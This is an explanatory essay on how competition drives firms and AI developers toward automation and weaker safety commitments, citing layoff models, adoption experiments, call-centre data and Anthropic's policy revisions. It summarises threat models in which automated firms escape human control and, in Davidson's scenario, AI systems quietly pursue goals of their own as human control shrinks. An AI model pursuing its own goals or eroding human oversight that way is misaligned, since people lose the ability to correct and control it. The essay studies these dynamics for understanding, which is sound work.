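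Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say a layoff trap would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, on a scale not yet seen. Some AI-exposed occupations have lost young workers since 2022, but Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring may also be responsible.

### When keeping people pays if others do

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the closest reply to *The AI Layoff Trap*, uses the same link between pay and demand but models a different game. It studies local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI. Each firm can keep a full team working with the AI or let the AI replace part of it. The full team costs a fixed amount in salaries but does better work, so the firm earns more on each dollar of sales. An automated firm has a smaller payroll but pays more of each dollar of sales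 to an AI supplier outside the region.

Suppose a full team costs $300,000 a year and a reduced one $200,000. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 60 cents with a reduced one. The full team is then worth having only if sales exceed $500,000. Customers from outside the region spend $375,000 at each firm, and local workers spend half their pay at local firms. Each firm's sales are therefore $525,000 if all firms keep full teams and $475,000 if all automate. With many firms in the region, one firm's choice barely affects the total, and its yearly profit is:

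| | Others keep full teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its full team** | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| **Firm automates** | $115,000 | $85,000 |

Firms deciding whether to automate are in an assurance game, so their expectations of each other can decide the outcome. A firm that expects its rivals to lay people off has reason to do so first.

The remedy can also be temporary. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms with full teams, much as California requires carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles to buy credits from those that sell more. In the example, a firm that is the only one to rebuild its team loses $5,000 a year, so a slightly larger payment would persuade it to rebuild. Once more than half the firms had full teams, sales would exceed $500,000 and the rest would have reason to follow. But hiring and training a new team costs money, and they find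 that if too few teams remain, it is better to let automation continue.

Better AI can turn this into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose AI improves until an automated firm keeps 65 cents of each dollar of sales, while a firm with a full team still keeps 80. A full team now pays only if sales exceed about $667,000, which they never do, so every firm automates. Each then earns about $109,000, less than the $120,000 each would earn if all kept full teams. How much people add to the AI's work therefore determines whether firms can avoid the less profitable outcome by agreeing on what to expect or need a lasting common rule.

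### The production web

The economic models cover only layoffs and profits. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) asks what might happen if firms kept automating until people no longer ran them.

In the main story, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every company adopts it, and over time they automate engineering and physical work too. Highly automated companies negotiate faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies are harming anyone. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Eventually the companies use up land,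 water and air that people need to live.

Critch then changes the details of the story. In some versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate to keep up, whereas in the first version companies stopped using them. In another, countries with strict regulation lose business to those without it and relax their rules. The result is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else leads. If that is right, one company's restraint achieves little, because another takes its place. Critch recommends making AI systems more considerate of human welfare, but also reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate more.

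The story begins with ordinary competition, as among the translation agencies, but its last steps need much stronger assumptions. Competition can force a company to produce efficiently, but it does not determine what the owners do with the profits. Shareholders could let AI run the company and still spend their dividends on houses, parks and clean water. The story's ending requires that they also lose control of the companies they own.

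Companies might give up human control a little at a time. A board that reviews every major decision may lose deals to a rival whose AI can sign at once, so it reviews fewer decisions. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the reviews slow growth. If oversight lowers a company's growth from 10% a year to 9.5%, after 20 years the company is still 91% as large as an otherwise identical rival without oversight. If oversight lowers growth from 30% to 20%, the company is only 20% as large as that rival. Critch's story doesn't estimate how much oversight would slow growth, so it shows how competition could remove human control but not how likely that is.

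### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from companies to governments and culture. People have influence over the economy and the state partly because both need their work. If AI does that work better, companies stop needing employees, and governments depend less on citizens' labour and taxes. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may make them more willing to hand over further decisions. Each change makes the others harder to resist, and people can lose power without any AI system seizing it.

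In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that everyone would lose power in this way. If people stop earning wages, the income goes to the people who own the companies and machines. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. Most people might become powerless, but the more likely result is that a small group of owners, executives and officials would hold most of the power. Davidson guesses that if developers make AI systems reliably do what people want, a world where everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that does not do what people want.

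Davidson also asks why the people at the top would keep competing until they lost control themselves. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier under the conditions they would face: there would be few of them, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. Ownership may protect ordinary people less well. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments depends on a government that may no longer need them.

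In the same essay, Davidson tries to make the strongest case for the opposite view. In his scenario, about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller companies compete to sell AI systems that spend part of their time pursuing worthless goals of their own. People who use these systems get ahead of those who refuse, even though humanity controls less each year. Users then adopt beliefs that justify this, and avoid AI systems that would tell them otherwise. This is a prisoner's dilemma among millions of people, which is much harder to solve than one among a few leaders.

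In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says that even giving each person an AI that faithfully represents them might not solve such problems. The co-author gives the example of neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might compete to make threats they cannot take back. The co-author is unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

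Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios because their feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that fear of advanced AI could provoke movements, conflict and sudden changes of direction before the technology arrives. People have often organised against technologies that threatened their livelihoods, so steady automation with no reaction seems unlikely. But resistance also has to overcome competition, because a strike at one company leaves its rivals free to automate. Only a law or an industry-wide labour contract would bind them as well.

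## Evidence from manufacturing, offices and communications

If competition pushes adopters to automate, managers should care how many of their rivals have done so. This is hard to test, because firms in one industry often adopt a technology at the same time for reasons unrelated to their rivals' choices. Two furniture makers may both buy robots in the same year because robots have become cheaper. To tell whether one influenced the other, researchers have to change what some firms believe about their rivals and keep everything else the same.

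### Telling Italian firms about their rivals

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run inside the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions between February and May 2025. Each firm first reported whether it used robots, predictive AI (which makes forecasts) or generative AI (which produces text and images). It then guessed what share of firms of similar size in the same sector used robots or AI. The researchers told a random half of the firms the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. Finally, every firm estimated how many of its rivals would use these technologies by 2027 and reported its own plans.

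Most firms thought their rivals were much less advanced than they were. Among firms that received no information, the average guess was 24.6 percentage points too low, and 93% of firms guessed too low by at least 2.5 points. Learning the actual share changed firms' plans for robots but had no clear effect on their plans for AI:

| By 2027 | Firms not told | Firms told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
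| Share of rivals expected to use robots or AI | 19.3% | 27.4% | 8.1 points |
| Firms planning to use robots | 37.6% | 44.3% | 6.7 points |
| Firms planning to use predictive AI | 48.1% | 50.2% | 2.1 points (not significant) |
| Firms planning to use generative AI | 52.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Dividing the 6.7 points by the 8.1 gives a rough measure of how strongly firms respond to their rivals. Cullen and colleagues make a more careful estimate that accounts for how wrong each firm had been. They find that when the share of rivals a firm expects to adopt rises by one percentage point, the firm's own chance of planning to use robots rises by 0.704 points.

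This differs from the layoff-trap model, in which a firm's best rate of automation is the same whatever its rivals do. If firms respond this strongly, changes in adoption can spread. Suppose a subsidy leads an extra 10% of firms to buy robots. Once the others expect this, another 7% follow, then another 5%, and the total eventually reaches about 34%. Restraint would spread the same way if firms could see it. But each round is smaller than the last, so if the costs and benefits stayed the same, a shared belief that nobody will automate would not keep an industry from automating. In practice the effect is probably weaker, since firms know so little about what their rivals are doing.

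Fear of falling behind was probably not the main reason these firms wanted AI. Firms that received no information expected only 19% of their rivals to use robots or AI by 2027, yet about half planned to use AI themselves. Many must have expected to be ahead of most of their rivals. Competition may still have motivated them, since a firm that automates first can take customers from slower rivals.

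### Why robots and not AI

Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the information affected plans for robots but not for AI. First, more firms already planned to use AI than robots, so fewer were left to persuade. Second, most firms that had AI were only experimenting with it, while most that had robots used them extensively, so a rival's robots may have seemed a more serious threat. Firms that used robots extensively typically spent 15.5% of their total investment on robots and AI, compared with 4% for extensive users of AI.

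The experiment's design may also have affected the result, because the researchers gave each firm a single figure that combined robots and AI. A machine-parts maker told that many of its rivals used "robotics and/or artificial intelligence" could reasonably have thought mainly of robots.

The experiment also could not measure the effect on AI plans precisely. The 90% confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, so the true effect could be about as large as the one for robots.

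Even the result for robots does not prove that firms felt competitive pressure. A manager who hears that many similar factories use robots may conclude that robots work well, and would want them even if the factory had no competitors. If competition were the main reason, firms in crowded markets should have responded more strongly. Instead, the response was somewhat larger in markets where a few firms dominated and among firms with high profit margins, though these differences could be due to chance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning from other firms must explain at least part of the effect.

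The experiment measured only firms' plans. A firm may not follow through because it fails to get a loan, finds that robots cost more than it expected, or changes its mind. Cullen and colleagues hope to use later surveys and tax records to see what the firms actually bought.

US data suggest that firms' plans for AI are fairly reliable overall. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it in June. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% were doing so up to early May. But a plan that a manager changes moments after reading about competitors may be less reliable than one the company has already budgeted for.

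### A second experiment with AI alone

Three of the same researchers repeated the experiment with a larger team in late 2025, asking only about AI. For *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 European countries. They told half the firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy.

This time, firms did change their plans for AI. Those that received the information planned to put 10.13% of their total investment into AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% for the others. When the share of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI rose by one percentage point, the firm raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect.

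Rivals' adoption may do more to raise a firm's spending on AI than to make it start spending, which would reconcile the two results. In the second experiment, 78% of firms without the information already planned to spend something on AI. The effect on whether a firm planned to spend anything was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, as in Italy.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence that competition is the cause. The response to domestic rivals was about twice as large in markets with many competitors (0.80) as in markets that a few firms dominated (0.42). It was also larger among small firms and firms that exported little. Baumann and colleagues warn that several of these comparisons are statistically weak. Managers may also learn more from firms in their own country, which face similar laws, wages and customers, so either competition or learning could explain the lack of response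 to foreign firms.

### What chief executives say

Surveys of chief executives appear to show stronger pressure. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 of them between February and April 2025, and 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. In a similar survey by IBM (2024), the figure was 51%, and 62% said they would take more risk than their competitors to keep an edge.

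The 64% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The question was about "some technologies" and did not cover how much money was involved, so an executive who had rushed into a cloud-computing contract could truthfully agree. Only 37% of the same executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology.

For *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), the consulting firm BCG surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. It asked what their organisations would do if their AI investments did not produce the desired financial results within 12 months. Only 6% said they would pull back. BCG reports that the other 94% would continue investing, including 24% that would add resources or hire outside experts and 70% that would stay the course or make strategic changes.

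A company can have good reasons to keep investing in AI after one disappointing year. The returns may take longer to arrive, just as a factory can take three years to pay for itself. The spending is also small relative to revenue. The executives expected to spend an average of 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, about twice the share in 2025. At that level, a company can absorb a year without returns more easily than it can rebuild a team it has disbanded.

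BCG also asked chief executives which statement best described how they felt about investing in AI. In the United States, 52% were confident that it would pay off, while 23% felt pressure to act or risk falling behind. In the United Kingdom the figures were 44% and 26%, and in India 76% and 3%. Fear of falling behind therefore seems to be a common motive but rarely the main one. This fear may be partly personal, as half of the chief executives said their job depended on getting AI right.

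IBM sells AI software and consulting, and BCG sells advice on using AI, so both benefit if executives believe that waiting is dangerous. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the foreword to the company's 2025 study that leaders who do not use AI are making "a conscious business decision not to compete". The survey answers may still be true, and IBM also published a finding unlikely to help its sales, that only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return. But neither company checked the answers against what firms spent. The European experiments are better evidence that firms respond to rivals, because they compare firms that differ only in what the researchers told them.

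### Manufacturing

Manufacturers have used robots for decades but have been slower to adopt AI. In Italy, 46% of firms in metals and engineering used robots in 2025, twice the average for all sectors. In the United States, Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that manufacturers are less likely than the average business to use AI. Industrial and property companies in BCG's survey expected to spend 0.8% of their revenue on AI in 2026, the lowest share of any group and barely more than the year before.

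AI can make a factory less productive at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues studied US manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI built up more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Their productivity and profits fell in the short run. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster, on average, than other firms. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because performance dips before it rises.

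McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and requires changes throughout a company, which are especially hard for established firms. For example, a factory that installs software to predict machine failures may have to reorganise its maintenance shifts and spare parts stock before it saves any money.

If AI costs a factory $2 million a year for two years and then adds $2 million a year to its profit, the factory takes four years to break even. A rival that waits makes more money in the first two years and falls behind in total profit only after the fourth. Competition could therefore hurt the adopter first, especially if it has large debts, and the rival only later. The rival might also lose less when it adopts AI, because it could copy methods that the adopter paid to develop.

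This gives manufacturers a selfish reason to wait, and their waiting can look like restraint. Some adopters may also fail during the dip, so the survivors' average growth overstates the gain a firm should expect when deciding whether to adopt. The data end in 2021, so they do not cover today's generative AI, which may be cheaper to try but may also require more reorganisation.

Claims of larger savings in factories often come from companies that sell the systems or advise on them. BCG, for instance, says it identified more than $400 million of "targeted savings" from AI across more than 200 factories for its client Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, but this figure is a goal rather than a measured result.

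The job losses that McElheran and colleagues found are also hard to attribute to AI alone, because the same factories were buying robots. But the losses show that some manufacturers cut staff before AI had made them more productive. Managers may have expected to need fewer people later, or needed to save money while productivity was down.

### Offices

Office-based industries have adopted AI faster. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists information, professional services, education and finance as the leading US sectors for AI adoption. Workers in these sectors mostly handle text and data, and a firm can give them a chatbot without rebuilding anything.

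Estimates of how far AI has spread depend on what the survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was between 50% and 60%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some probably did so without their managers' knowledge.

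Europe is at a similar stage. *AI diffusion in the EU* (Salas Fumás, 2026) reports that adoption among firms in the European Union rose from 7.6% in 2021 to around 20% in 2025. Baumann and colleagues, whose study of 12 countries includes smaller firms, found that 70% of firms reported some use of AI but only 9% reported significant use. Almost half of the firms that used AI did so very infrequently.

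If four out of five US firms can still do business without AI, competition has not yet forced most firms to adopt it. A local plumber, for example, loses few customers when another plumber uses a chatbot to write invoices. But most firms without AI are probably not showing restraint. Many may lack the skills to use it, or have no work that it could do more cheaply. Evidence of restraint would require finding firms that could profit from AI but chose not to use it, and ordinary adoption surveys do not distinguish them from other firms without AI.

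The financial gains from AI have disappointed many executives. In IBM's 2026 survey, only 10% of chief executives said advanced AI was mainly driving growth, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). Two years earlier, 49% had expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. AI may still have cut their costs, and a firm that gains mainly from lower costs has more reason to cut staff than one that is expanding.

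Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) report in *Adopting and investing in AI* that European firms that use AI are more likely to expect higher sales. But young and venture-backed firms adopt AI more often, and they would expect to grow faster anyway.

Companies may be giving up oversight to adopt AI faster. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives between January and April 2026. Eighty percent said their chief executive had ordered a transformation with AI, and 77% said adoption was already moving faster than their organisation's controls, according to Athens CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026). Only 11% felt fully ready for the number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) they expected to be running within a year. IBM sells tools for managing AI, so it gains from reporting such a gap, but the executives had little reason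 to exaggerate a problem in their own departments.

There is little sign so far that AI has reduced overall office employment. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites a June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear link between AI use and changes in US employment. It also cites an August study from Stanford in which workers aged 22 to 25 did worse in occupations more exposed to AI. Employers mostly hired fewer of them rather than dismissing them. High interest rates and past over-hiring may explain part of the drop in hiring.

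A firm that hires fewer beginners can save money at other firms' expense. It takes years to train a junior accountant, who may then leave for a competitor. If AI can do the simple work that used to cover part of the cost of training, each firm has more reason to hire experienced staff from other firms instead of training its own. If they all do this, they may run short of experienced accountants. Punongbayan proposes paid apprenticeships to prevent this, but a firm that pays for apprenticeships when its rivals don't also risks training their staff.

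### Call centres

Call centres are among the clearest tests of whether AI reduces employment, because chatbots can do much of their work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the global number of call-centre workers 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, which had not happened in any other quarter since 2009. The most recent year-on-year fall was the steepest.

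The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. This timing does not prove that chatbots caused it, but a comparison with other office jobs provides stronger evidence. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in line with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It then stalled or fell, while other white-collar work kept growing. A general economic slowdown would probably have hurt both.

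Official US figures are consistent with this. The country had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 by early 2026, a fall of 3.7%, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The trade magazine also puts annual staff turnover in US call centres at 30% to 45%. At 30%, a company could reduce its workforce by a tenth in about four months by not replacing people who leave. Automation can therefore proceed without the large layoffs that attract public attention.

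Job growth in the Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of call-centre work, seems to contradict this. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times. The wider outsourcing industry grew by 3.7%. The industry has lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the original target was ambitious from the start, as it required growth of 9.6% a year.

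Both sets of figures can be right. Global employment falls if other countries lose more jobs than the Philippines gains. AI may even help move the work there. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when AI helps with language. A US company can then cut costs by sending calls to Manila instead of to a chatbot. The Philippine figures also include back-office work, so they do not measure call-centre jobs alone.

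The number of workers a call centre needs also depends on how many calls it receives. Punongbayan cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. At that rate, a company would need 13% fewer workers to handle the same number of issues, but it would need just as many workers as before if customers brought 15% more issues, perhaps because they got answers faster or because the company won business from rivals. The growth in the Philippines may not last. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace some of this work. US proposals to bring call centres home could also reduce it, whatever happens with AI.

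Call-centre operators have strong commercial reasons to automate. Revelio Labs reports that TP, a global operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. If so, an operator that kept all its staff would be in much the same position as the translation agency that refused to use AI.

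Most former call-centre workers do not move into better jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The companies that run call centres do not bear the lost pay, so it gives them no commercial reason to automate more slowly.

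### Media and advertising

Media and advertising companies can use AI to produce text, images and video, which tempts them to cut creative staff. *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (Your AI Reference, 2026) reports that the US information sector, which includes publishers and broadcasters as well as software companies, had the highest rate of AI use in the Census survey, at 39.7%. Companies in advertising, media and telecoms told BCG they expected to spend 1.4% of their revenue on AI in 2026, up from 1.0%. That is below the average for all industries, so wide use does not necessarily mean heavy spending.

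BCG reports that Reckitt, which makes household products, doubled its output of good-quality marketing work with AI and cut routine tasks by up to 90%. BCG is describing its own client, and "up to" gives the best result instead of the typical one. The example does not show whether Reckitt sold more or employed fewer people. But if the savings are real, advertising agencies must compete with their own customers as well as each other, because a company that can make its own adverts needs agencies less.

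Publishers face a similar problem when readers cannot easily tell careful reporting from cheap AI text. A newspaper that pays reporters to check facts competes for advertising revenue with sites that publish thousands of unchecked articles. It can keep its reporters if subscribers will pay for accuracy. A free site funded by advertising earns money from each visit whether or not its articles are true, so it gains less from checking them.

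### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have replaced staff with AI and then changed their minds. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but kept the assistant.

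In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank workers' union challenged the cuts before Australia's workplace tribunal and argued that calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised and let the workers keep their jobs. It admitted that it had not properly considered its business needs and that the jobs were not redundant.

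Both companies acted mainly for practical reasons rather than on principle. Klarna found that its service had got worse, and Commonwealth Bank found that it still needed the workers. The bank also faced a legal challenge, so its decision was not entirely voluntary.

These reversals show that competition can slow automation when customers notice poor service. *Where will call center workers go* says a call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI. It attributes several cases of firing and rehiring to AI that was not yet good enough, and adds that customers strongly prefer to deal with people.

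Suppose a human call costs $5, an AI call costs 10 cents, and losing a customer costs the company $200. Each AI call saves $4.90, so one lost customer cancels the savings from about 41 calls. Replacing human agents saves money only if AI drives away fewer than one extra customer per 41 calls. A company that rehired people because AI was losing too many customers would have a reason to replace them again once a better model made fewer mistakes.

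## What happens to safety commitments under competition

Several developers have promised in writing to hold back if their models become too dangerous. The argument's fourth premise is that such promises do not bind. Most of them are in safety frameworks, which the developers write and can change themselves. A framework therefore restrains a profit-seeking developer only while breaking or changing it would cost more than keeping it.

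### Why a cheap promise becomes expensive

Suppose a young developer promises to stop work for three months if a model crosses a danger threshold before the right safeguards are ready. It estimates a 10% chance of this happening and expects the pause to cost $300 million, so the promise costs it $30 million on average. If the promise attracts staff and customers worth $50 million, it is profitable. Three years later, a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. The developer has already gained the $50 million, and keeping the promise now means a certain pause instead of a 10% chance of one. The company is also much larger, so stopping would cost far more than $300 million.

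The cost of a pause can rise quickly. Losing a fifth of a quarter's revenue to a pause would have cost Anthropic about $280 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.4 billion a year later.

When the promise falls due, a developer that cares only about profit will keep it if

*q* × *L* > *C*

where *C* is the cost of keeping the promise, *L* is what the developer would lose if outsiders established that it had broken it, and *q* is the chance that they would. If *C* is $3.4 billion and *q* is one half, *L* has to be more than $6.8 billion. A clear trigger raises *q*, because everyone can see when the promise falls due, and so does an outside evaluator with access to the company's data. Fines raise *L*, and so do customers and employees who would leave. But a developer that can cancel the promise a week before it falls due avoids all of this, so a credible promise also has to be costly to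 withdraw.

Part of *L* is reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that rivals almost always become more interested in that practice after a few such conversations. A developer known for breaking its word would lose this hiring advantage, though Amodei gives no figures for its size.

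Legal penalties are small compared with the cost of a pause. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. At that maximum, 3,400 violations would cost a developer as much as a $3.4 billion pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

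Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 as a series of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

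The promise had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build better classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic turned on all the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

But Anthropic also loosened the policy's terms, as the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025, the same month the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state.

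Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. It found, for instance, that the three-month schedule led its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones, and it argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. These reasons may be sound, but Anthropic could act on them without outside approval, so readers of the policy could not tell whether a change was a sensible correction or just suited the company.

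The policy also contained an exception for rivals' conduct, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces through successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protection, even if no catastrophe was imminent. It would then also press the US government to act.

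### What the 2026 revision changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the promise to pause. The company divided its safeguards into those it would apply whatever its rivals did and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had, but moved protection against theft by the most capable state-backed hackers into the recommendations.

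In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them in public. It described the goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, point out that the revision reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. If a rival is careless, Anthropic may end up with the same safeguards under either policy, but only the old one would have required it to invoke an exception and defend its decision.

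An appendix to the current version sets out when Anthropic will delay development and deployment. The terms apply to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
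| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

This is how a cautious player behaves in an assurance game, but Anthropic requires more confidence than the earlier example did. With the payoffs used there, restraint was the better choice once the other firm was more likely than not to restrain. Anthropic wants strong evidence that every close rival has strong safeguards. If it had four close rivals and thought each was 90% likely to have them, independently of the others, the chance that all four did would be only 66%.

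If every developer adopted the same terms, each could wait for the others to go first. The terms also leave out the most dangerous situation, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover, but that leaves the decision entirely to its own managers. It added this wording in April 2026 and later kept it.

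### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on all developers. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

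The company also gave reasons unrelated to its rivals. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Some of the required safeguards might have been impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

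Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said that because crossing a threshold would force a costly slowdown, the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes this, adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The remark supports the case for outside checks, since a developer with billions of dollars at stake should not be the only one to decide whether its own commitment has been triggered.

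People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for this impression. A reader replying on the forum LessWrong recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now see developers' safety promises as worthless.

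Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to see it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and admitting to high risk in a report would attract much less attention. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

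Customers do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the revision. Its revenue more than doubled the next quarter, and investors later valued it at about $1.5 trillion. These figures suggest that *L*, the loss from going back on a safety promise, was small compared with the billions that a long pause would have cost. They do not show that *L* was zero, because better models may have won more customers than the broken trust lost.

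### The first threshold under the new policy

The new policy faced a test within nine months, over its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and if AI is a plausible cause of much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold.

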